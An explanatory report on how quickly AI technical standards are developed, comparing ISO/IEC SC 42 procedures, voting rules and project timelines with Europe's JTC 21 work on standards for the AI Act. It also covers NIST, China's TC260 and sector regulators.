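# How Fast AI Technical Standards Are Made: ISO/IEC, Europe, the United States, China and Sector Regulators Compared

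## What an AI technical standard is and who writes them

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements, methods or definitions for a product, process or organisation. Some standards set a measurement, such as paper size, while others set a test method or the procedures a company should have in place. AI technical standards cover AI systems and the organisations that build, sell or use them. International committees write many of these standards and government agencies write others, and the work can take from a few months to many years.

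EN 18286, a recent example, is the first European standard written to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an organisation that supplies AI systems and follows the standard has to define, implement and maintain a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures and responsibilities. BSI, the British standards body, lists data management, risk management, testing, monitoring after sale and the handling of changes among the activities the Act expects such a system to cover. So a company that retrains a model its customers already use needs a written procedure for making the change and someone responsible for it.

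That requirement contains no number. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard setting under the AI Act, contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can check a sample against it. They doubt that experts can do the same for "high-risk" AI, the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The field is too diverse, and nobody has decades of experience with the products. Companies will need expert judgement to follow these standards.

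### Kinds of document

People often call any official technical document a "standard", though these documents differ in who agreed to them and in what happens to a company that ignores them. Most of the vocabulary for describing them comes from two organisations in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country.

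| Document | Who agrees to it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | National bodies, by a qualified majority | Voluntary |
| Technical specification (TS) | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote | Voluntary; may contain requirements |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | A simple majority of those members | Voluntary; may contain requirements |
| Technical report (TR) | A simple majority of those members | None; information only |
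| European Standard (EN) | National members of the European bodies, by weighted vote | Voluntary for companies; national bodies must adopt it |
| Harmonised standard | The same weighted vote, after a request from the European Commission | Voluntary, with a legal benefit once the EU cites it |
| Agency guidance | The agency alone, often after public comment | Not binding, but it tells companies how the agency thinks |
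| Binding technical regulation | A legislature, or a regulator with powers under a law | Mandatory |

ISO and IEC publish lighter documents when a full standard can't be completed or would come too late. Their common rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), allows a technical specification when the subject is "still under development" or when a full standard has failed to win enough votes. A publicly available specification (PAS) answers an urgent market need, and a committee can make one by adopting a document already published by an outside organisation. Competing specifications on the same subject may coexist if none conflicts with an International Standard. ISO gives a PAS at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into a full standard or withdraw it.

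The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. Under the agreement, governments are expected to base their regulations on International Standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary ISO or IEC standard can later become part of national law.

### The bodies

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. ISO gives 2017 as its creation date, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Each country has one vote. Participating members must vote, while observers receive the drafts and may comment. ANSI, the American standards body, runs the secretariat,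 and the chair, Wael William Diab, is also American. The conveners of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China when ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed them.

JTC 21 is the European counterpart of SC 42. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its sister body for electrotechnical matters) set it up in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Its job is to adopt international standards, including SC 42's, where they are suitable, and to write new ones where European law needs something else. EN 18286 is one of the new standards. SC 42 had already produced a management system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the AI Act. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC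 do not pay them. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, and only the national members vote.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce with no power to regulate AI companies. Its staff write frameworks and guidelines, usually put drafts out for public comment, and decide on the final text themselves, without a vote by countries or companies. Its best-known AI document is the *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, which is voluntary. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, casts the American vote in SC 42, not NIST.

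China's TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and much of the country's work on the security of generative AI goes through it. Its members come from government bodies, companies, universities and research institutes inside China, and they vote on drafts. The Standardization Administration of China then approves and issues the national standards. Those with the prefix GB are mandatory, and those with GB/T are recommended. TC260 also issues technical documents of its own, which need no such approval. (ISO has an unrelated TC 260, for human resource management.)

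In medicine, road transport and aviation, a regulator decides what may go on the market, and separate committees write much of the technical detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues its own guidance on AI in medical devices. Governments vote on many vehicle rules at a United Nations forum in Geneva. Aviation authorities make their own decisions but draw on documents from industry associations such as EUROCAE, the European organisation for civil aviation equipment, whose member organisations supply the experts. ISO and IEC also have committees for medical equipment (IEC/TC 62), vehicle electronics (ISO/TC 22/SC 32) and aircraft (ISO/TC 20), in which each country has one vote. All three committees can read SC 42's documents, and EUROCAE is also an official partner of SC 42.

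### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC now work from a single set of rules, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026. Nearly every AI standard published so far was developed under the older rules, which had a separate supplement for JTC 1 but much the same sequence of steps. Committees use the abbreviations to label drafts.

1. **Proposal (NP).** A country, or another body with the right to do so, proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the country gives its reasons.
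2. **Working draft (WD).** A working group writes the text. Countries and partner organisations nominate its experts, but the countries' experts act in a personal capacity once they are there. Many of them work for companies. India, for example, proposed a specification on verifying and validating AI systems, and its project editor was Raghavendra Bhat of Intel India, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30*.
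3. **Committee draft (CD).** All participating and observing members may comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus does not require unanimity. A country that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing but no veto, and if the chair is in doubt a two-thirds vote can settle it. The chair may also skip this step when the experts already agree.
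4. **Enquiry (DIS, for draft International Standard).** The full draft goes to every national body in the organisation, including those that do not sit on the committee. They vote and send comments. The working group then revises the text.
5. **Final vote (FDIS, for final draft International Standard).** The same national bodies vote again, and nobody may make technical changes any more. A draft that passed enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.
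6. **Publication.** The central offices correct errors and issue the document.

Technical specifications and reports take a shorter route, from working draft to a single vote inside the committee.

The enquiry and the final vote use the same two tests. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are votes against that come without technical comments. The second test is usually harder to pass. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote and nobody else does, a draft with 33 votes in favour and 16 against passes the first test but fails the second, because about a third of the votes are against. It could have at most 12 votes against and still pass. If 15 observers also vote in favour, the 16 votes against are exactly a quarter of the 64 votes, and the draft passes.

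Each country first settles its position, normally in a national committee that mirrors the international one, such as India's LITD 30 for SC 42. Companies, authorities and campaign groups give their views at this level. In Europe, CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance states that these parties do not vote and that each national member must collect and balance their opinions.

European drafts follow a similar path, from a new work item through drafting, a public enquiry and a formal vote to publication. A draft at the enquiry stage has the prefix "prEN", as on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority plus 71% of the weighted votes. A large country therefore counts for more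 in a European vote than in an ISO one, where Germany and Malta have one vote each.

When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes on the draft twice, once among all members and once among "Blue-type" members only. A draft that fails the full count still passes if the Blue-type members approve it.

Approval also has stronger consequences in Europe than at ISO, whose members are free to adopt an International Standard or not. The national members of CEN and CENELEC must publish each European Standard unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Long before the vote, once CEN or CENELEC adopts a project, its members may not publish competing national standards on the subject without permission. To avoid duplicate work, CEN and ISO can also develop a text together and vote on it in parallel under the Vienna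 Agreement.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

Companies do not have to follow a standard just because a committee has published it. The EU has the most formal method of giving standards legal consequences. It is based on Regulation 1025/2012, which names CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI as the organisations that adopt European standards (European Union, 2012). A law such as the AI Act states in general terms what a product must achieve. The Commission then sends these bodies a standardisation request, a formal order with a deadline, and their experts fill in the technical detail.

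After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it matches the law. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, a step called citation. From that day, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove it.

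EN 18286 went through both steps in 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. In the three months between those dates, complying fully with the finished standard gave a company no legal presumption. Anyone measuring how long a harmonised standard takes therefore needs to specify which of the two dates is the end point.

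An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity applies only to the articles listed there. Pouget and colleagues point out that gaps can arise when a working group drops very controversial material to get a draft through the vote, which leaves the standard short of what the Commission asked for.

Using a cited standard remains voluntary. A provider may comply in another way, based on its own or a lawyer's reading of the AI Act, but it then has to show the authorities that it complies.

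Other jurisdictions have looser arrangements. The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards, and a device maker can declare conformity to one instead of submitting some of the evidence otherwise required. In China, a recommended GB/T standard becomes compulsory in practice when a law or regulator makes it a condition of approval.

The European standards now being drafted cover high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice. Providers can use it to show how they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

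## How development time is measured, and what the rulebooks promise

Development time is the number of months between a starting event and a finishing event. A figure such as "four years" means little unless the reader knows which two events were used. For EN 18286, measuring to citation instead of adoption added three months. Choosing an earlier starting event can add years.

### Starting and finishing events

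There are four common starting events:

- Political request: a public authority asks for a standard, as the European Commission does with a standardisation request. Committees also start projects on their own initiative, and those have no such date.
- Preliminary work: a committee studies whether a standard is worth writing. ISO and IEC call a registered study of this kind a preliminary work item.
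- Approved project: the members vote for the proposal and the project enters the committee's work programme. The official ISO/IEC clock starts here.
- First public draft: people outside the committee can read the text and comment on it. For an ISO/IEC standard this normally happens at the enquiry.

And there are four common finishing events:

- Approval: the final vote closes with enough votes in favour.
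- Publication: the standard goes on sale.
- Legal citation: this exists only for harmonised European standards.
- Date of application: the day from which a law or regulator expects people to comply. It can fall well after publication.

The right start and end points depend on the question. A measure of how efficiently a committee works would run from project approval to publication. A company waiting for legal certainty cares about when the standard is cited. A measure of how quickly institutions react to a new technology has to start at the request or the preliminary work.

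### A worked example: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is SC 42's management system standard for AI, and public records exist for most of its stages.

Work on the standard began before the project was approved, because ISO and IEC require a justification study before a committee may write a management system standard. At its Tokyo meeting in October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group under Jim MacFie of Canada to write the study by April 2020. By 7 September 2020, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) listed the standard as an approved project, so approval probably came between April and that date.

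The first committee draft followed some time between November 2020 and September 2021, the period that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) covers. During the enquiry that came next, AI Standards Hub, a British website about AI standards, told its readers to send comments on the draft by 2 January 2023. The last vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023). IEC (2023) gives 18 December as the publication date.

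| Clock starts at | Date | Months to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work (advisory group) | October 2019 | 50 |
| Approved project | April to September 2020 | 39 to 44 |
| First committee draft | November 2020 to September 2021 | 27 to 38 |
| First public draft | About October 2022 | About 14 |
| Final vote opens | 6 October 2023 | 2½ |

The date of the public draft, 10 October 2022, is an estimate made by counting back 12 weeks, the length of an enquiry, from the British deadline. So a critic could correctly say that the standard took more than four years, and a defender that it took fourteen months.

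The range widens further if the end point changes. Ending at approval instead of publication shortens the time by only 17 days, but ending at a national edition can make it much longer. The Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), published its copy of the European edition on 7 May 2026, 79 months after the Tokyo meeting, with the same text that ISO and IEC published in 2023.

Voting took up little of the time. If there was only one committee draft, open for the usual 8 weeks, and the enquiry ran for the usual 12, countries spent 28 weeks considering drafts, including the eight-week final vote. That is six and a half months out of at least 39. Experts and officials spent the rest writing drafts, settling comments and preparing texts for the next ballot. About nine months passed between the British comment deadline and the start of the final vote.

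Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, most standards need no justification study, so their preliminary work may be shorter or leave no public record.

### The ISO/IEC time limits

Under the older rules, each project had a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months. The committee manager proposed the track after considering market needs and risks, according to an ANSI process guide. In a July 2026 list of new projects, ISO (2026) still had an electric vehicle charging standard on the 36-month track. The list had separate columns for target, limit and cancellation dates.

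ISO (2026) announced in a May circular that the tracks would disappear on 5 October. One limit of 36 months now covers every project except preliminary work items. The rules work like this:

- The clock starts when the project enters the work programme. It stops when the project reaches the approval stage, which means that the central office has registered the final draft for its last vote.
- If a project has not reached that stage after 36 months, the central office cancels it automatically. It also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry six months before the limit.
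- An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Technical specifications and reports get none.
- Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count.
- Preliminary work items have a limit of their own, 24 months, after which the central office cancels them too.

Extensions already existed before this. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for ISO/IEC 42102, a classification of AI methods, despite a British objection.

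The limit doesn't cover the start or end of the process. Before the period it covers, a committee may spend 24 months on a preliminary item and 12 weeks on the proposal vote. Afterward, the office has 12 weeks to send out the final draft, the vote lasts six weeks, and publication may take another six. With the 12-month extension, a project can take about 80 months, nearly seven years, without breaking a rule.

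It is unclear whether 42001 would have met the new limit without an extension. Its final vote opened at least 37 months after the project was approved, but registration can come up to 12 weeks before the vote, so the project might just have made it. The advisory group's six months would not have counted towards either limit, because an advisory group is not a preliminary work item.

The stricter limits may also change what committees do before the official timing starts. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026) is an openly personal and "somewhat cynical" blog post on ISO27001security by a long-time member of SC 27, the information security committee alongside SC 42. It recommends settling the scope, and preferably having a fairly complete draft, before even registering a preliminary item. This would weed out vague projects but could also discourage ambitious ones. The post predicts that some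 standards will be less polished, and warns that a country that dislikes a standard could raise side issues until the project misses its deadline and is cancelled. If committees draft earlier, recorded development times will fall even where the work takes just as long.

### The shortest possible time, and the shortcuts

The rules also imply a minimum. These are the lengths in the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC rulebook:

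| Stage | Normal length | Shortest option |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal vote | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Working draft | No fixed length | Nothing, if the proposer brings a finished draft |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Skipped |
| Enquiry | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | 6 weeks | Skipped |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 6 weeks |

A project that goes through every stage at its normal length, with one eight-week committee draft, needs 38 weeks of ballots and consultation plus up to six weeks for publication, or about ten months. With every shortcut, the total drops to 20 weeks plus publication, which is about six months from the start of the proposal vote or about four months from project approval. These totals are minimums because they exclude time for writing and answering comments.

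Besides skipping the final vote, committees have these shortcuts:

- The chair can cut the proposal vote to eight weeks after consulting the proposer and the officials involved. Only 8 or 12 weeks are possible, nothing in between.
- The chair alone can now decide to skip the committee draft. Before October 2026 this took a decision of the whole committee.
- If a draft goes out for a second enquiry, that vote lasts eight weeks instead of 12.
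- A committee can adopt a suitable document that another organisation has already written. The document has to fit the committee's scope and fill a recognised gap in its programme, and the process has to meet the World Trade Organization's requirements on consensus. This adoption process replaced both the older fast-track procedure and a separate route that JTC 1 had for outside specifications.
- A committee can publish a lighter document instead, such as a technical specification. The 2026 rules removed one version of this, in which a committee turned a draft that had failed its vote into a publicly available specification.

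Some of these save less time than they seem to. Skipping the committee draft saves eight weeks of consultation, but countries then make their first formal comments at the enquiry. If those comments lead to technical changes, the draft needs a final vote or a second enquiry.

The minimum time is calculated differently for the other bodies. For a text that JTC 21 writes itself, the enquiry and the formal vote set the minimum, and the wait for citation adds to it if the Commission requested the standard. The obvious ways to save time in Europe are to adopt a finished SC 42 text or to vote in parallel with ISO. TC260 can save time by issuing its own technical document instead of a national standard. NIST has no fixed limit, and it holds no ballot, so no voting period sets a minimum. The agency decides how long outsiders get to comment.

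### Two biases in any average

The average development time of published standards leaves out projects that are still running. This matters a lot for a young committee such as SC 42, which had 49 of its 93 entries in ISO's catalogue still under development in June 2026. Suppose four projects started in January 2024 and will take 18, 24, 36 and 60 months. The true average is 34.5 months, but an average taken in June 2026 would include only the two quickest and come to 21 months. A fairer method would keep the other two in the sample and record them as "at least 29 months".

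Cancelled projects distort the average in the same direction, because it includes only finished projects. If the central office cancels the 60-month project, the remaining three average 26 months, although none of them went any faster. The automatic cancellations that began in October 2026 will lower ISO/IEC averages in this way, so a drop over the next few years would not by itself show that committees had sped up.

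Renumbering can also hide how long a project has taken. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30* listed India's proposal on verifying and validating AI systems as ISO/IEC 17847. By June 2026 the catalogue listed a draft with nearly the same title, numbered as part 3 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Someone who searched only for the new number could easily miss the earlier years.

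The other bias comes from counting adopted texts as new work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC 42001 and was published in July 2024, seven months after the original. DIN's *Information technology*, the page for Germany's adoption project, gives a starting date of 19 November 2025. The Slovenian edition of the same European text came out less than six months later. In a table of national projects, India and Slovenia would look several times faster than SC 42, but neither had to write the standard.

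SC 42's early record has a similar problem. Its 2020 business plan lists five publications on big data, but the committee inherited that work from an older JTC 1 group in May 2018. One of the five, a set of terms and definitions, came out in February 2019, nine months after the transfer. Two others came out in January and February 2018, before SC 42 had held its first meeting. Development times for new editions need similar care, because the experts start from a published text. SC 42's report on AI use cases, for example, appears in the catalogue as a withdrawn 2021 edition, a current edition and a revision in progress.

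## Project records: ISO/IEC's AI committee (SC 42)

ISO/IEC 42001 took 39 to 44 months from project approval to publication, which is close to normal for SC 42. In a sample of twelve other SC 42 projects, the seven finished ones with the most certain dates took a median of about 40 months.

### Twelve projects

ISO's public entry for a finished standard gives the month of publication but no approval date, so approval dates have to come from committee papers. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) gives exact dates for the projects of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. For other projects, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) summarises each SC 42 meeting and lists the proposal votes the committee agreed to launch. Approval normally follows about three months later.

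Deadlines also help date a project's approval, because in Filip's list they fall a whole number of years after it. For example, SC 42 approved its specification on treating bias on 14 February 2022, and the deadline was 14 February 2025. The list gives a deadline of 9 August 2025 for the impact assessment standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). SC 42 had agreed to launch the proposal vote in April 2022, so approval probably came on 9 August 2022.

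Some publication months are also estimates, based on the committee's annual reports and on iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, an online shop's list ordered from newest to oldest.

| Document | Subject | Project approved | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22989 | Terminology | March 2018 to March 2019 | 19 July 2022 | 40 to 52 |
| 23053 | Framework for machine-learning systems | Before October 2019 | June 2022 | At least 32 |
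| 23894 | Risk management guidance | Before October 2019 | 2023 | At least 39 |
| 5338 | AI life cycle processes | June to October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 to 42 |
| 5259-1 | Data quality, overview | June to October 2020 | July 2024 | 45 to 49 |
| TS 6254 | Explainability | February 2021 | June to September 2025 | 52 to 55 |
| TS 12791 | Treatment of bias | 14 February 2022 | October to December 2024 | 32 to 34 |
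| 12792 | Transparency | 15 February 2022 | October 2025 to April 2026 | 44 to 50 |
| 42005 | Impact assessment | August 2022 | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
| 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | January to February 2023 | June to September 2025 | 28 to 32 |
| TS 42119-3 | Testing: verification and validation | July 2022 | Not by June 2026 | At least 46 |
| 24970 | Logging | 15 March 2024 | Not by June 2026 | At least 26 |

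The median of about 40 months comes from the seven published documents from 5338 to 42006, which took between 28 and 55 months. The starting dates of the three oldest projects are less certain. JTC 1's summaries from October 2019 onwards list no proposal vote for them, so they were almost certainly approved before then. iTeh Standards lists a due date of 7 March 2022 for 22989, which suggests it was approved three or four years before that date. Including these three projects and the two unfinished ones puts the median between 39 and 50 months.

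The sample isn't random, since it contains projects with traceable dates and no technical reports. But it shows how widely times vary, even between projects that started together. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed at the same meeting to launch the proposals for impact assessment and for verification and validation. The impact assessment standard came out after 34 months, while the verification and validation project was waiting for a second committee vote after 46.

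The two newest standards in the sample, 42005 and 42006, were among the quickest. This may mean that SC 42 is getting faster, but slower projects from the same years are still running.

The logging standard has the best-documented stages. It entered the work programme on 15 March 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2024). The enquiry opened twenty months later and ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). On 5 June 2026 the standard's project editor reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) that it had just reached the final draft stage. The experts therefore dealt with the enquiry comments in less than four months, compared with about nine months for ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the time went into the text before the enquiry.

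### What the resolutions show about slippage

SC 42 meets twice a year and votes on changes to its timetable. At its 2024 meetings, in Seoul in April and Versailles in October, it made at least ten changes affecting nine projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024; *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Seven of the changes put a project on the 36-month track.

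The last column below comes from ISO's catalogue.

| Project | Decision | New publication date | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22989 and 23053, first amendments | 36 months (April) | 26 October 2026 | Enquiry closed |
| TR 5259-6, data quality visualisation | 36 months (April) | 29 August 2025 | Published |
| 23282, evaluating language systems | 24 months (April) | 5 October 2025 | Committee draft, comments closed |
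| TS 17847, now 42119-3 | 36 months (April), then nine more (October) | 30 July 2025, then 10 July 2026 | Awaiting a second committee vote |
| 25059, second edition, quality models | From 24 to 36 months (October) | 1 September 2026 | Enquiry closed |
| 25029, AI-enhanced nudging | From 18 to 36 months (October) | 20 April 2027 | Enquiry under way |
| TR 18988, AI in health informatics | 36 months (October) | 26 April 2026 | Awaiting committee vote |
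| 42102, AI methods and capabilities | Nine more months (October) | 30 April 2027 | Enquiry under way |

Members rarely objected to these decisions. The United Kingdom objected to the extension for 42102 and to the longer track for 25059, and abstained on 25029. Japan objected to the longer track for the health report. These resolutions still passed, and the other changes passed unanimously.

SC 42 often moves a deadline long before a project reaches it. It extended 42102 about 15 months into a 36-month project. It moved the nudging standard, which covers AI systems that steer people's choices, to a longer track six months after approval, and did the same for the second edition of 25059 after seven months. Filip had noted that the 24-month track for 25059 was still feasible if the committee draft was ready by the end of 2024, but he called the situation complex and suggested considering 36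 months.

This makes final deadlines a poor test of punctuality. The bias specification came out before its February 2025 deadline, but only because SC 42 had earlier moved the project to the 36-month track to make room for a second committee vote. A study that compared publication dates with the last recorded deadlines would count it as on time. The impact assessment standard came out ten weeks before its due date, but the catalogue would not show any earlier change to its timetable either.

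The revised dates weren't reliable either. Six projects or series had a publication date from the 2024 resolutions that fell before June 2026:

- 5259-6, 23282, 17847 and 18988, all in the table above. For 17847 this is the first of its two dates.
- The three-part 22440 series on functional safety, due on 1 April 2026.
- A report on human-machine teaming, 42109. SC 42 first set April 2025 and then April 2026.

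None of these projects came out on time. By June 2026 only 5259-6 had been published, while 22440 and 42109 were still at the committee draft stage. SC 42's annual report of September 2025 did not yet list 5259-6 among its publications.

Under the older rules, a project could run months past its limit, as the explainability specification did. Its 36 months ended in February 2024, and SC 42 granted nine more, to 10 November 2024. By then, experts had agreed on the comments but were slow to put the changes into the text. The specification came out no earlier than the end of May 2025, at least six months after the extended limit. Under the newer rules, the same delay could have led to automatic cancellation, depending on when the project reached the approval stage.

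### Plans and output

SC 42's business plans contain few dated targets, which makes it hard to check the committee's progress against them. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* listed one publication as imminent, TS 4213 on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things, and forecast the completion of "a second set of AI projects". TS 4213 came out soon afterwards.

A better test is to follow the projects that the plan listed. It had 29 active items, two of them preliminary studies. This is what happened to the other 27:

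| By | Published, of 27 |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 18 |
| September 2025 | 23 |
| June 2026 | 25 |

Half of them were published by April 2024, 19 months after the plan. The two still unfinished in June 2026 were the health report and the specification on verification and validation, whose deadlines had both already been moved. Because the 27 projects were at different stages in 2022, these figures measure how quickly the committee clears its work, not how long a standard takes from the start. They suggest that SC 42 finishes nearly everything it approves, though late.

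Fewer of the newer projects have been published. SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) listed 23 new projects, excluding preliminary studies. By June 2026, 21 months later, SC 42 had published three of them, two technical reports and one technical specification, but no full International Standard. One of the three, a report on environmental sustainability, wasn't really new, since SC 42 had approved it at its meeting in October and November 2022.

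The plan's roadmap for health care shows a similar gap. It described a health care part of the terminology standard as "commencing now", after a vote that closed on 29 July 2024, but nearly two years later the project was still in the working draft stage.

SC 42's own totals look like this:

| Year to September | Published in the year | Published in total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 14 | 29 |
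| 2024 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| 2025 | 8 | 40 | 61 |

In the year to September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 added 17 projects and published eight documents. At that rate of publication, clearing the 61 active items would take more than seven years. This overstates the backlog, because the count probably includes preliminary studies, as it did in 2022, and some of these will never become projects. Even so, the number of active items more than doubled in three years, while annual output stayed between seven and twelve documents in the years shown.

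By June 2026, ISO's catalogue had 44 published entries, including one that ISO had withdrawn, alongside the 49 under development.

### Generative AI

The committee published its two basic AI documents, the terminology standard and the framework for machine-learning systems, in mid-2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the public soon came to think of AI mainly as generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Neither document had focused on such systems.

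At its next meeting, in April 2023, SC 42 approved reports on synthetic data and benchmarking, and agreed to launch proposals on topics including human oversight and a taxonomy of AI methods. None of the new titles mentioned generative AI. The committee then decided to amend the two existing standards instead of writing new ones. Counting back 36 months from their publication date puts the approval of both amendments at about 26 October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release.

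In April 2024 SC 42 gave both amendments 36 months, even though an amendment changes only part of a text. It set the committee draft for October 2025, which left two years for writing and only one for comments, voting and publication.

By June 2026, 32 months after approval, both enquiries had closed, so the October 2026 target still looked possible. Even if SC 42 met it, the amendments would have taken 36 months. That is shorter than the median of 40 for the sampled documents, but longer than the standards for impact assessment (34) and auditing bodies (28 to 32) took, and both of those were entirely new texts. SC 42 approved the logging standard almost five months after the amendments, but it had already reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The amendments could still overtake it if they needed no technical changes after the enquiry, since they could then skip the final vote.

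These amendments saved little time partly because they went through a committee draft and an enquiry, as a new standard does. Having less text to write shortens only the drafting stage. Definitions in a terminology standard also affect every document that uses them, so countries have reason to argue over a few lines. By June 2026 SC 42 had registered a second amendment to each standard, before the first had come out.

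Other work on generative AI started later:

- **Risks.** In 2024 the committee's members voted 23 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to launch a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI. In June 2026 a technical specification on the subject, 25568, was out for comment as a committee draft.
- **Quality of output.** SC 42 agreed in October 2024 to launch a proposal for a standard on the quality of data that generative systems produce. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected. The project, 25590, won approval anyway, but had no committee draft by June 2026.
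- **Testing.** The 2024 plan described a specification on red teaming, which means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses, as "under discussion". By June 2026 it was an approved project, as was a specification on testing systems that answer text prompts with text. Neither had reached a committee draft.

In its September 2025 roadmap, the testing group reserved part 8 of its series for systems that keep learning after release, a topic it expected to reach in five years or more. By June 2026, part 8 had become the specification on text prompts. So the committee can change its priorities within months, though finishing a document takes years.

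As of June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, SC 42 had published no document with generative AI in its title. Some of its published standards do apply to generative systems. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a chatbot company can follow it. But the published standards lacked material on the particular features of these systems, such as how to describe them or test their output. Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, was further behind. The data group had put data management for agents on its 12-month list in September 2025, but no project title in the June 2026 catalogue mentioned agents.

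### What the catalogue dates leave out

The official times omit preliminary work, which can be long. SC 42 registered a preliminary study on ethical and societal concerns in April 2022. The study led to a technical specification, 22443, which the committee approved as a project in September 2023. In June 2026 the specification was waiting for its committee vote. It was officially 33 months old, but work had begun 50 months earlier. The catalogue doesn't list preliminary items, so the link between the study and the specification appears only in committee papers.

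Official project times can also leave out work done in other committees. The nudging standard started in JTC 21, the European committee, and SC 42 took over the lead under a joint arrangement. Its official start date is April 2024, which leaves out the European drafting. Filip's report raised the question of whether that earlier work was a reason to reconsider the track. The international experts agreed on major changes in their first meetings, and the project ended up with twice its original time. Similarly, the committee's overview of testing AI systems, 42119-2, began under a different number in a series that belongs to SC 7, the software engineering committee.

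Times measured to publication also include the months after the experts have finished. According to ISO/IEC (2024), the final text of the impact assessment standard reached the approval stage on 18 October 2024, seven months before publication. The new 36-month limit covers only the time up to that stage. Measured that way, the standard took 26 months instead of 34, so official figures under the new rules will look shorter than the times in the sample above even if the work goes no faster.

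## Project records: the European standards for the AI Act (JTC 21)

JTC 21 cannot vote to move the deadlines for the standards that support the AI Act, as its ISO/IEC counterpart SC 42 can for its own work, because the European Commission sets them. The Commission has set two deadlines, April 2025 and 31 August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both. By October 2026 the committee had finished one standard, EN 18286, out of a set that has to cover ten subjects.

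### Two requests, two missed deadlines

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC had 23 months, until April 2025.

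The AI Act was still a proposal at that point. Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in June 2024, so the experts spent more than half of the 23 months working from a draft that could still change. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. In April 2025, the month of the deadline, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish the work in 2026.

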